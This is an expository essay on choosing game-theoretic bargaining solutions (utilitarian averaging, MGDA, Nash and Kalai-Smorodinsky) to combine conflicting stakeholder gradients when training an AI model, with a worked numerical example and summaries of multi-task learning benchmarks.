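# Which bargaining solution should govern training updates that serve many conflicting stakeholders

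## A training update as a bargaining problem

Developers train an AI model by making many small changes to its internal numbers, each of which should improve the model's score on some measure. When one model has to serve several groups, each group has its own measure, and a change that helps one group can harm another. The developers need a rule for combining the changes the groups want into one. Game theorists have studied problems of this form since 1950. They call this the bargaining problem, in which parties with different interests must settle on one outcome from a set of possible agreements. Several rules used in machine learning match solutions that game theorists have proposed. Averaging the changes the groups want gives the utilitarian solution, the outcome with the largest sum of gains. MGDA maximizes the smallest gain, and Nash-MTL maximizes the product of the gains. The choice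 of rule affects how much each group gains from training.

### Pluralistic alignment

Alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. For language models, the standard method has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between answers and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) objected that this fits the model to an "average" preference and treats the differences between people as noise. Commercial pressure has a similar effect, because the usual deployment pipelines reward a single, consistent pattern of responses, according to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026). Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to train AI to serve people whose values differ, without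 assuming one shared set of preferences.

Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways a model might do this. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the positions that people reasonably hold, such as expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions, or keeping current access. A steerable model that is told to put people with limited mobility first answers according to that priority. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population would, say 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time.

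Whichever of these a developer aims for, somebody must also decide whose preferences define success. Wu and Bodhwani show with a small calculation how pooling groups can mislead. In their example, two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that predicts 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second matches the overall rate of one half exactly but gets both groups badly wrong. Measuring each group separately would expose the error, and the bargaining approach starts from these separate measures.

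The bargaining framing also assumes that all groups share a single model. If every group had its own model, nobody would need to bargain. Personalization reduces the conflict, since a model that knows who is asking can answer different people differently, but all those answers still come from the same parameters.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that combining preferences is only part of pluralism. Assistants trained on human feedback tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, so a model can represent every view across its user base while each user hears only their own. No rule for combining measures, including a bargaining solution, will fix this unless one of the measures penalizes repeating users' views back to them.

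### Losses, gradients and conflict

A model's parameters are a list of numbers θ, often billions long, that determines how the model turns an input into an output. A loss function assigns to θ a single number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples, so lower is better. Each stakeholder i, a person or group, has a loss ℓ_i, which the developer might compute from the answers the stakeholder preferred.

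The gradient g_i is the list of slopes of ℓ_i, one for each parameter. Pictured as an arrow, it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of the rise. Training moves the other way. An update Δ takes the parameters from θ to θ − Δ, and for small steps

ℓ_i(θ − Δ) ≈ ℓ_i(θ) − g_i·Δ.

The dot product g_i·Δ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Equivalently, it is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. To first order, it is the amount by which stakeholder i's loss falls, which is stakeholder i's *gain*, and a negative gain is a harm.

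Suppose the developer takes a step purely for stakeholder j, with Δ = g_j. Stakeholder i then gains g_i·g_j. If this is negative, the two gradients conflict, and helping j raises i's loss. *ProSocialAlign* (2025) uses the sign of the cosine between gradients to find conflicts between desired attributes of a language model's answers. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) applies the test to languages that share a model and finds that the conflicts are concentrated in a few of its layers.

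Finnish speakers gain nothing if a model is bad at Thai, but the gradients for the two languages can still conflict because both need the same parameters for different jobs. The gradients for two political groups may conflict because the groups want opposite answers to the same prompt. The dot product is negative in both cases, so its sign alone doesn't show whether people disagree or the model merely lacks capacity.

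Even when objectives conflict, there may well be something to bargain over. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), a study of preference training for language models, points out that a plain weighted sum of two conflicting gradients can miss a direction that would improve both objectives.

### The set-up

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. In his example, Bill and Jack have no money and can only barter. Bill's goods include a book and a whip, and Jack's include a pen and a knife. Nash represented such a situation by the set of all pairs of utilities (numbers for how much each person values an outcome) that some agreement would produce, together with the disagreement point, which is the pair that results if there is no deal. A bargaining rule picks one point from the set.

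Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, carried this over to training. Their players were tasks, among them the prediction of eleven properties of molecules and ten skills for a simulated robot. With stakeholders in place of tasks, the translation runs as follows:

- The players are stakeholders 1 to K, each with a gradient g_i.
- The possible agreements are all updates Δ in a ball of radius ε, that is, all updates of length at most ε.
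- Stakeholder i's utility is its gain, u_i = g_i·Δ.
- The disagreement point is Δ = 0: the parameters stay where they are, and everybody gains nothing.

In training, the developer computes the update, and a group whose preferences went into the data cannot veto it. In a real negotiation, either party can walk away and so bring about the disagreement. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that a bargaining rule can be read as a prediction of what negotiators will settle on or as a prescription such as an arbitrator might give. Only the prescriptive reading fits a training update.

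The zero point can also be challenged. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) treats each preference in language-model alignment as a player with its own gradient, much as Navon and colleagues treat tasks, but argues that strictly avoiding conflict causes training to stall. Its method allows an update that hurts one preference if the "dominant coalition" gains enough. This may get training moving again, but it leaves the preference outside the coalition worse off, at least for a while.

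Let U be the set of stakeholder gains that permitted updates can produce. Any weighted average of two updates in the ball is also in the ball, and because gains are linear in Δ, it yields the same weighted average of their gains. U is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Nash needed lotteries to make the set convex (a couple who cannot agree on the park or the cinema can toss a coin), but here averaging the updates is enough.

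The shape of U can be worked out exactly. Put the gradients side by side as the columns of a matrix G, so that the list of gains is u = GᵀΔ. Suppose the gradients are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The shortest update that delivers the gains u is then Δ = G(GᵀG)⁻¹u, and its squared length is uᵀ(GᵀG)⁻¹u. The gains are attainable exactly when this update fits into the ball:

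U = {u : uᵀ(GᵀG)⁻¹u ≤ ε²}.

The set of feasible payoffs is a solid ellipsoid centred on the disagreement point. If two groups have identical gradients, the ellipsoid flattens into fewer dimensions but stays convex. Navon and colleagues assume that the gradients are linearly independent to exclude such cases.

The matrix GᵀG contains only the dot products between gradients. With two stakeholders, the bargain therefore depends on just three numbers, even in a model with a billion parameters. These are the lengths of the two gradients and the angle between them. Two disputes with the same three numbers get the same outcome, even if one concerns hate speech and the other the use of bullet points. Bargaining theorists call this property welfarism, and Kıbrıs notes that it has long drawn criticism.

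### The running example

Suppose stakeholder A has a gradient of length 4, stakeholder B has a gradient of length 1, and the angle between them is 120 degrees. Their dot product is g_A·g_B = 4 × 1 × cos 120° = 4 × 1 × (−1/2) = −2, which is negative, so the gradients conflict. In coordinates, g_A = (4, 0) and g_B ≈ (−0.5, 0.87). Every update has length 1, and a rule's score is the pair of gains it produces, with A's gain first.

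The attainable pairs fill the ellipse u_A² + 4u_A·u_B + 16u_B² ≤ 12. Four updates mark out its useful edge:

| Direction of the update | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Along A's gradient | 4.00 | −0.50 |
| 30 degrees from A's gradient, towards B's | 3.46 | 0.00 |
| 90 degrees from A's gradient, towards B's | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Along B's gradient | −2.00 | 1.00 |

The full-length updates that harm neither stakeholder lie between the second and third rows. A can gain up to 3.46 without harming B, and B can gain up to 0.87 without harming A.

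Several things could explain why A's gradient is four times as long as B's. A's members may care more about the matter, the model may currently serve them worse and so need more correction, or somebody may have written A's loss in larger units. We can't tell from the gradients which explanation is right, and much of the difference between the rules is in how they treat that factor of four.

### Six axioms

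In this literature, an axiom is a property that a bargaining rule may or may not have. F(U) denotes the gains that a rule selects from the attainable set U, and F_i(U) denotes stakeholder i's gain.

*Pareto optimality* requires that no attainable outcome leave somebody better off than F(U) and nobody worse off; in symbols, no u in U has u_i ≥ F_i(U) for every i and u_i > F_i(U) for some i. Nash used a weaker version, which excludes an outcome only if both parties could do better at once. For an ellipsoid the two versions coincide, because its surface has no flat stretches. A Pareto optimal rule always takes a step of the full length allowed.

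*Symmetry* requires that if U stays the same under every reordering of the stakeholders, then F_1(U) = … = F_K(U). U has this property when the stakeholders' gradients have equal length and the same angle between every pair. Nash meant the axiom to express equal bargaining skill. Training involves no negotiation, so there the axiom means only that the solution does not depend on the stakeholders' identities.

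*Scale invariance* means that the units used to measure each stakeholder's gains don't affect the outcome. If we multiply each stakeholder's gains by its own positive number, c_1 to c_K, U becomes cU, and the axiom requires F(cU) = cF(U). Suppose a developer multiplies A's loss by ten. A's gradient becomes ten times as long, but a scale-invariant rule produces the same update to the model, and only the figure for A's gain changes. Nash took this for granted, since the utilities in his theory have no natural unit. Navon and colleagues consider it the one axiom that is not natural for multi-task learning, but they adopt it because without it a single long gradient can dominate the update.

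*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the choice to stay the same when only unchosen options are removed. If V is a subset of U and still contains the outcome F(U), then F(V) = F(U). Suppose a developer freezes some of the model's layers, which shrinks the attainable set. If the update chosen earlier did not change those layers, the rule must choose it again. Kıbrıs prefers the name "contraction independence" because it is disputed whether the lost options were irrelevant.

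*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces that axiom with one about options that appear. Let a_i(U) be stakeholder i's best attainable gain among the outcomes in U that harm nobody. *Individual monotonicity* requires that F_i(V) ≥ F_i(U) whenever V contains U and a_j(U) = a_j(V) for every stakeholder j other than i. In other words, a stakeholder does not lose when the attainable set grows and nobody else's best attainable gain changes. In the running example, the best gains are 3.46 for A and 0.87 for B. A variant of the definition also counts outcomes that harm others, which gives 4 and 1. The ratio is four to one under both definitions, so the choice between them doesn't affect this example, though it can matter with three or more stakeholders.

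*Strong monotonicity*, which goes back to Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), drops the condition about the others. It requires that if U is a subset of V, then F_i(V) ≥ F_i(U) for every i. So when the developer unfreezes a layer, which expands the set of possible gains, no stakeholder's gain from the step may fall.

No rule has all six properties on every bargaining problem. Only the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of gains, satisfies the first four, and it violates both monotonicity axioms. Bargaining problems that come from gradients are simpler. With two stakeholders, rescaling both gradients to length 1 makes the ellipse symmetric, so Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance are enough to determine the outcome. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions differ over independence of irrelevant alternatives and individual monotonicity, but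 these axioms affect the outcome only when there are three or more stakeholders.

### When there is nothing left to bargain over

We can draw the gradients as arrows from a single dot on a sheet of paper. An update helps a stakeholder if it points less than 90 degrees away from that stakeholder's arrow. In the running example, A's arrow points east and B's points 120 degrees counter-clockwise from it, towards the north-west. A gains from every direction on the eastern half of the sheet, and B gains from every direction on the half that its arrow faces. The two halves overlap in a wedge 60 degrees wide, from 30 degrees north of east to due north. The wedge, including its edges, contains the non-conflicting updates, which are those that give no stakeholder a negative gain. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) describes the same region, for any number of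 gradients, as their dual cone.

As B's arrow turns further away from A's, the wedge narrows. It closes when the arrows point in exactly opposite directions, because whatever helps A then harms B. One fifth of A's arrow plus four fifths of B's is then zero. With three stakeholders, the wedge can close without any two arrows being opposite. If the arrows spread around the dot like the spokes of a wheel, every direction is at least 90 degrees from at least one of them, and the triangle joining their tips contains the dot.

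Parameters with this property are *Pareto stationary*, meaning that there are weights λ_i ≥ 0 that add up to 1 and make Σλ_i·g_i = 0. To first order, no small update from such a point helps everyone. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) uses Pareto stationarity as the standard measure of whether a gradient-combination rule has converged.

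Pareto stationarity is a weaker condition than Pareto optimality of the parameters. Every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary, but the converse needs extra assumptions, such as that all the losses are strictly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). Neural network losses are not convex, so a training run can stop at a stationary point even though very different parameters, which small steps can't reach, would serve every stakeholder better.

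### One step and a whole run

For a single step, the rules closely match bargaining solutions. Hu and colleagues derive three of the rules from one optimization problem, in which the update maximizes a mean of the gains minus a penalty on the update's length. The arithmetic mean gives averaging, the geometric mean gives Nash-MTL, and replacing the mean with the smallest gain gives MGDA.

A training run consists of thousands of such steps, and the match does not automatically carry over to the whole run. Each bargain begins where the previous one ended, so the disagreement point moves with the parameters. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with one parameter, x, and two losses, x² and (x − 1)². The first stakeholder wants x = 0 and the second wants x = 1. Between these points, the gradients 2x and 2(x − 1) have opposite signs,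 so every point is Pareto stationary, with weights 1 − x and x.

Suppose training starts at x = 0.9. No step helps both stakeholders, and a rule that never increases either one's loss will leave x there, with losses of 0.81 for the first and 0.01 for the second. If the two had bargained once over the final value of x, with a loss of 1 each as the disagreement point, both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would have put x at 0.5, for a loss of 0.25 each.

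## Averaging the gradients, the utilitarian rule

The simplest rule for combining the stakeholders' gradients is to add them and take a step along the sum. Dividing the sum by the number of stakeholders changes its length but not its direction, so summing and averaging give the same update when the step length is fixed.

The sum of gains from an update Δ is

Σ g_i·Δ = (Σ g_i)·Δ = s·Δ,

where s is the sum of the gradients. For an update of length ε, this equals ε times the length of s times the cosine of the angle between s and Δ. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when Δ points the same way as s. The update with the largest sum of gains therefore points along the summed gradient, which makes averaging the utilitarian solution.

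In the running example, the two gradients add up to about (3.5, 0.87), an arrow of length √13 ≈ 3.61. A's gain is (16 − 2)/√13 ≈ 3.88 and B's is (1 − 2)/√13 ≈ −0.28, so the update makes B worse off. The update points 14 degrees away from A's gradient, and the wedge of non-conflicting updates begins at 30 degrees. At 30 degrees, A would gain 3.46 and B would lose nothing. With averaging, A gains 0.42 more and B loses 0.28, which a utilitarian accepts because the total rises.

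This harm occurs only when the gradients conflict and A's is sufficiently longer than B's. If the gradients have lengths a and b and the angle between them is θ, B's gain has the same sign as b + a cos θ. At 120 degrees, for example, B loses only if A's gradient is more than twice as long as B's. If the gradients are equally long, both stakeholders gain unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

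Because averaging allows some harm, it can continue where more cautious rules stop. In the earlier example with the losses x² and (x − 1)², those rules stopped at x = 0.9. The two gradients sum to 4x − 2, so averaging moves x down to 0.5, where the two losses are equal. Every step follows the slope of the total loss, so each step and the whole run have the same objective.

### Pooled data

Most developers put every group's examples into one dataset, draw from it at random and reduce the average loss, without computing a separate gradient for each group. As Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) point out in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, the gradient of a sum of losses is the sum of their gradients, so one pass through the network is enough. Most rules that combine gradients in some way other than a weighted average need a separate gradient for each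 stakeholder, so the computation they require grows with the number of stakeholders.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) note in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* that if a fraction w_i of the pooled examples comes from stakeholder i, the expected loss is Σ w_i·ℓ_i. Ordinary training on pooled data is thus the utilitarian rule with each stakeholder weighted by its share of the data. Researchers call minimizing such a fixed weighted sum *linear scalarization*.

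With weights w_A and w_B in the running example, B gains when w_B > 2w_A, and A gains when w_B < 8w_A. Pooled training therefore harms B if B supplies less than two thirds of the data, and harms A if B supplies more than eight ninths. Small groups are at a disadvantage here, especially if their gradients are short.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem has three premises:

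- Each person's preferences between lotteries obey the standard axioms of expected utility, so the person acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function U_i.
- The preferences of society, or of whoever chooses on its behalf, obey the same axioms.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too.

Society's utility is therefore a weighted sum of individual utilities, Σ w_i·U_i, plus a constant. If society also prefers any lottery that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, the weights are positive.

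In outline, the proof starts from the third premise, that society's utility depends only on the list of individual utilities. If we choose between two lotteries by tossing a fair coin, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two lotteries, and by the second premise so is society's. The same holds for a biased coin, with the averages weighted by the bias. A function that turns averages of its inputs into the same averages of its outputs must be linear.

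Anyone who wants society to maximize the smallest utility, or the product of utilities, must therefore reject one of the premises. Peter Diamond (1967), in a comment on Harsanyi's paper, attacked the second premise. Suppose an indivisible good can go to either of two people, and society is indifferent between the two outcomes. The premise implies that society is also indifferent between giving the good to one of them outright and tossing a coin for it, although only the coin toss gives both a chance.

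Even if we accept all three premises, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Utilities of this kind have no natural unit, so we can multiply A's utility by ten and divide A's weight by ten without changing society's ranking. "Equal weights" means nothing until somebody decides how a unit of A's utility compares with a unit of B's. Harsanyi thought that people make such comparisons by imagining themselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes, but this claim is not part of the theorem. Amartya Sen objected that utilities derived from choices between gambles may not measure how well off people are, in which case adding them does not give total welfare.

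### Arbitrary units

A training loss is even further removed from welfare. It ranks models from better to worse for a stakeholder, but its expected value may not rank lotteries between models as the stakeholder would. Murthy, Gupta and colleagues (2026) stress in *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* that differently scaled losses can represent the same preferences. For example, squaring a positive loss preserves its ranking of models but multiplies its gradient by twice the current loss, so if A's loss is 5, A's gradient becomes ten times as long.

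The next table shows the results of averaging in the running example when a developer multiplies A's loss by various factors. All gains are in the original units.

| Factor applied to A's loss | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.00 | −0.48 |
| 1 | 3.88 | −0.28 |
| 1/4 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1/10 | −0.46 | 0.92 |

Everyone's preferences are the same in every row. The choice of units alone decides whether training harms B, harms neither or harms A, so averaging violates scale invariance. A group that could inflate its own loss would have a reason to do so. In practice, the developer who writes the loss functions also sets the weights that Harsanyi left unspecified, often without noticing.

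### Experiments in defence of averaging

Despite these problems, averaging has done well in tests. Nearly all of the evidence comes from multi-task learning, where the stakeholders are tasks. By 2022, researchers had proposed many specialized rules and reported that these rules beat averaging. Two teams then reran the comparisons, taking more care with the averaging baseline.

Kurin and colleagues summed the task losses with equal weight and used standard regularization techniques, which stop a network from memorizing its training data. They tested this on CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of faces with 40 attributes, each treated as a separate task. The sum reached an average accuracy of 90.9%, and the specialized rules scored between 90.2% and 91.0%. PCGrad, which removes conflicting components from the gradients, took about 35 times as long as the sum per pass through the data. On 50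 simulated robot skills, no rule was significantly better than the sum. Each run took 15 hours with the sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

Their explanation is that the specialized rules act as regularizers. MGDA, for example, can stop at any Pareto stationary point, even if the total loss could still fall. Stopping there reduces memorization, but ordinary regularization does so with less computation.

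Xin and colleagues tuned the weights as well. They trained 54 small translation models from English into French and Chinese, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90% and trying six learning rates for each mix. The best of these models traced the Pareto front, the set of loss combinations that Pareto optimal parameters produce. MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods all reached this front but did not improve on it. When the researchers paired French with Romanian, which had far less data, a mix of roughly 30 to 70 gave the best test results in both languages. The specialized methods settled near equal weights and did worse.

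Computing separate gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. When the team used that time for deeper models instead, both languages improved. Adding depth works when tasks compete for capacity, but it would do little for two political groups that want opposite answers to the same prompt. None of these experiments included such a pair.

The ranking of methods also depends on the evaluation metric. Accuracy averaged over 40 attributes is itself a utilitarian measure, and it can hide poor accuracy on one of them. Xin and colleagues found that MGDA ranked above PCGrad when French had nine tenths of the evaluation weight, but below it when the weights were equal. A well-chosen data mix beat both methods at every weighting.

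### Compromises that no weights can reach

If every loss is convex, each point on the Pareto front minimizes some weighted sum of the losses, so a developer can reach the whole front by varying the weights. Xin and colleagues cite this theorem, but it does not apply to neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

Suppose that training can produce only three models. The first gives A a loss of 0 and B a loss of 10, the second reverses these losses, and the third gives each of them a loss of 6. All three are Pareto optimal. With weight w on A and 1 − w on B, the models' weighted losses are 10(1 − w), 10w and 6. One of the first two is always 5 or less, so no choice of w selects the balanced model.

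Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, prove that this happens in simple linear networks with one shared layer that is too narrow to fit every task. The attainable losses then form several curved surfaces, and a balanced compromise can lie where surfaces meet, at a point where no weighted sum has its minimum. For a shared layer of width one, weighted sums can reach the whole front only if the tasks' ideal predictions can all be made non-negatively correlated with each other by flipping the signs of some of them. For tasks drawn at random, the probability of this shrinks exponentially as the number of tasks grows.

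They also trained such a network to predict three of the torques in a robot-arm dataset, using 100,000 random weightings. The solutions clustered in the corners and along parts of the edges of the front, where one or two tasks do well at the expense of the rest. MGDA found balanced solutions in the middle. The proofs cover only linear networks whose shared layer has width one or is one unit too narrow. The researchers don't dispute the results of Xin and colleagues, but they argue that the convex theorem cannot explain those results.

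Hu and colleagues show that switching at random between two trained models makes the set of expected losses convex, so weighted sums can reach every point on its front. In the three-model example, choosing between the first two models with a fair coin gives each group an expected loss of 5, compared with 6 under the balanced model. If losses were utilities, the coin toss would be preferable under Harsanyi's premises. But a single toss leaves one group with a loss of 10, and a new toss for every query can give contradictory answers to the same question.

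### Retests since 2025

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, suspected that the earlier benchmarks were too easy, so they made them harder and tuned all methods the same way. The table gives the average change in performance relative to training a separate model for each task, so negative numbers mean that sharing a model reduced performance.

| Test | Equal weights | Tuned fixed weights | Best specialized rule |
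|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping digits: classify one, redraw the other | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes), three tasks | −5.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| QM9 (molecules), eleven properties | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Equal weights did worse against the specialized rules as the tasks' gradients agreed less. They did about as well where the average cosine between a task's gradient and the mean direction was about 0.7, but far worse on QM9, where it was about 0.3. Their results were also uneven across tasks. On Cityscapes, one task came out 3.5% better than when trained alone, while a measure of another fell by 16.8%. EDM, one of the specialized rules, limited that fall to 3.2%.

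Well-chosen fixed weights closed almost the entire gap, but Gama and Grassi found them by first running a specialized rule and copying the weights it settled on. On QM9, weights copied from one such run gave results ranging from about −50% to −95%. So averaging can still match the specialized rules if someone knows the right weights. *AutoScale* (2025) calls finding them efficiently a major open challenge and proposes a method that finds them within a single training run.

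Modern optimizers don't apply the combined gradient directly. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning*, note that Adam, a standard optimizer, typically mixes one part of the current gradient with nine parts of a running average of earlier ones. On Cityscapes, they found that a specialized rule produced a direction that suited both tasks, but this mixing then pulled the update away from both. Even if a rule guarantees that its step harms nobody, that guarantee may not hold for the update the optimizer applies.

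Their scores also show that benchmark rankings can depend on optimizer settings. In their main comparison on the two-task version of Cityscapes, equal weights perform 22.6% worse than separate models, Nash-MTL 6.8% worse and MGDA 44.1% worse. But in their tests of optimizer settings on the same dataset, MGDA beats Nash-MTL with Adam's defaults, scoring 7.3 to Nash-MTL's 24.9 (lower is better). The best result in the main comparison, 3.1% better than separate models, comes from combining a lightly reweighted sum of the gradients with Muon, a newer optimizer. Muon does some of the rebalancing that the specialized rules were designed to do, because it brings the strong and weak directions of an update to equal strength.

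## MGDA, which maximizes the smallest gain

In the running example, averaging leaves B worse off because A's gain outweighs B's loss. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds an update that helps every stakeholder, whenever one exists. *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (Désidéri, 2012) proved that MGDA converges to a Pareto stationary point. *Leveraging Variable Sparsity to Refine Pareto Stationarity in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu and Yu, 2025) reports that other researchers had proposed the same method in 1980 and 2000. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) adapted MGDA to deep neural networks.

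### The shortest vector in the hull

MGDA chooses its update from the weighted averages of the gradients, with non-negative weights λ_i that add up to 1. These averages form the convex hull of the gradients. If we draw the gradients as arrows from the origin, the hull of two gradients is the line segment between their tips, and the hull of three is a triangle. MGDA uses the point of the hull closest to the origin, which is the shortest vector d = Σλ_i·g_i. If the hull contains the origin, d is zero, the parameters are Pareto stationary and training stops.

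For two stakeholders, Sener and Koltun give a formula for the weight on A:

λ_A = (g_B·g_B − g_A·g_B) / |g_A − g_B|².

A negative result counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1. In the running example, A's weight is (1 + 2)/(16 + 1 + 4) = 1/7, which leaves 6/7 for B. The shortest vector is about (0.14, 0.74). Rescaled to length 1, it points 79 degrees away from A's gradient and 41 degrees away from B's, and each stakeholder gains 0.76. Under averaging, A gained 3.88 and B lost 0.28. Switching to MGDA therefore lowers A's gain by 3.12 and improves B's result by 1.04, and the sum of gains falls by more than half.

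With more stakeholders, Sener and Koltun start with equal weights and repeatedly shift weight towards the stakeholder who gains least from the current combination, until the weights settle. This needs only the dot products between gradients. To avoid computing a separate gradient for each stakeholder, they use gradients with respect to the output of the shared layers, which a single backward pass provides. With 40 tasks, this shortcut reduced training time from 430 hours to 16. However, it measures the length of gradients in the space of that output rather than the space of the parameters, so the gains from the resulting update need not be equal.

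### Why this maximizes the smallest gain

The proof begins with a lower bound on everybody's gain. Suppose we move from d a small fraction t of the way towards some gradient g_i. We are still in the hull, so the new vector cannot be shorter than d. Its squared length is

|d|² + 2t·d·(g_i − d) + t²·|g_i − d|².

For small t, the last term is negligible next to the middle one, so the middle one cannot be negative. Therefore g_i·d ≥ |d|², which means every stakeholder gains at least |d|² from the update d.

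The weighted average of these gains is Σλ_i(g_i·d) = d·d = |d|². Since no gain is below |d|², every stakeholder with positive weight must gain exactly |d|², and those with zero weight gain at least that much.

It remains to show that no other update of the same length has a larger smallest gain. For any update Δ of length ε, the smallest gain is at most the weighted average of the gains:

min g_i·Δ ≤ Σλ_i(g_i·Δ) = d·Δ ≤ ε·|d|.

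Rescaling d to length ε gives every stakeholder a gain of at least ε·|d|, which matches this bound. The largest possible smallest gain is therefore ε times the length of the shortest vector in the hull.

Mathematicians call two problems linked in this way duals. Here, one problem searches over updates, with one dimension per model parameter, and the other searches over stakeholder weights, with one dimension per stakeholder. The second search is far easier when a billion-parameter model serves ten groups.

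In practice, the step length varies. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) explains that standard MGDA penalizes long updates by half their squared length, which makes the solution d itself, without rescaling. Steps therefore get shorter as the conflict gets worse. In the running example, d has length 0.76, but if the angle between the gradients were 170 degrees, its length would be 0.14. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) calls MGDA conservative and reports that it often learns much more slowly than other methods. An attacker could also shorten the steps by submitting a gradient opposed to somebody else's.

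### When the gains are unequal

If the angle between A's and B's gradients were 60 degrees instead of 120, the formula would give A a weight of −1/13, which counts as 0, so the shortest vector would be B's gradient. A step of length 1 along it would bring A a gain of 2 and B a gain of 1. Another step of the same length would give each a gain of 0.96, which is worse for both. MGDA thus maximizes the smallest gain and equalizes gains only where this doesn't lower the smallest one. *Meta-model-assisted MGDA for multi-objective functional optimization* accordingly describes the slopes along MGDA's direction as "often equal by construction".

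Bargaining theorists usually assume that players can throw utility away, which makes the largest equal gain the same as the largest smallest gain. *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity* (Carvalho, 2021) calls a set of outcomes with this property comprehensive. If A can gain 2 while B gains 1, for example, both can also gain exactly 1. The egalitarian solution, which requires exact equality, picks 1 and 1, but this is only weakly Pareto optimal because A could gain 2 without reducing B's gain. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes an extension that distributes such leftover gains, and in this example it gives the same gains as MGDA.

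### Kalai's monotonicity theorem

Kalai showed that the egalitarian solution is the only one on comprehensive sets that satisfies symmetry, weak Pareto optimality and strong monotonicity, which means that nobody loses when the attainable set grows.

In the running example, the proof starts with a smaller problem whose attainable outcomes are all pairs of gains between 0 and 0.76, which form a square. Symmetry requires both stakeholders to gain the same amount, and weak Pareto optimality requires that amount to be 0.76. The example's ellipse of gains contains this square, so strong monotonicity requires each stakeholder to get at least 0.76 there too. The only such point in the ellipse is its egalitarian solution.

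No pair of gradients produces a square, so this proof depends on applying the axioms to problems that never arise in training. A developer who cares only about gradient updates could accept the axioms for those updates and still ask why they should hold for squares.

Dropping symmetry leaves a larger family of rules, the *proportional solutions*. Each fixes a ratio of gains in advance, such as two units for A to every one for B, and raises the gains as far as possible at that ratio. Kalai's theorem singles out this family by replacing symmetry with two mild conditions: everybody gains something if everybody can, and multiplying all utilities by one common factor rescales the outcome by that factor. Carvalho discusses Alvin Roth's later version of the theorem, which uses independence of irrelevant alternatives and a form of individual monotonicity. Proportional solutions can satisfy both because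 they give up scale invariance.

*Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extends the result to games where subgroups can also cooperate. Given other weak axioms, egalitarian solutions are again the only monotonic ones.

MGDA has only part of this property. Its smallest gain can never fall when the attainable set grows, since every earlier update is still available. But a stakeholder who was gaining more than the minimum can end up gaining less. In the 60-degree example, suppose the developer unfreezes one more parameter, which affects only B's loss and has a slope of 1. MGDA now gives both stakeholders 1.41, so A's gain falls from 2 to 1.41 even though the attainable set has grown. The egalitarian solution with free disposal raises both gains from 1 to 1.41, but it satisfies strong monotonicity only because it discards A's surplus before the change.

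### Comparing gains between people

Equal gains mean little unless one unit of A's gain is worth as much as one unit of B's. Samet and Kalai therefore define equal compensation in "interpersonally compared utilities". *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) distinguishes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, in which utility numbers describe only each person's own choices, from the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, in which they measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay.

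The next table repeats the test from the section on averaging, in which a developer multiplies A's loss by various factors. All gains are in the original units.

| Factor applied to A's loss | A's gain under MGDA | B's gain under MGDA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1/4 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1/10 | 2.77 | 0.28 |

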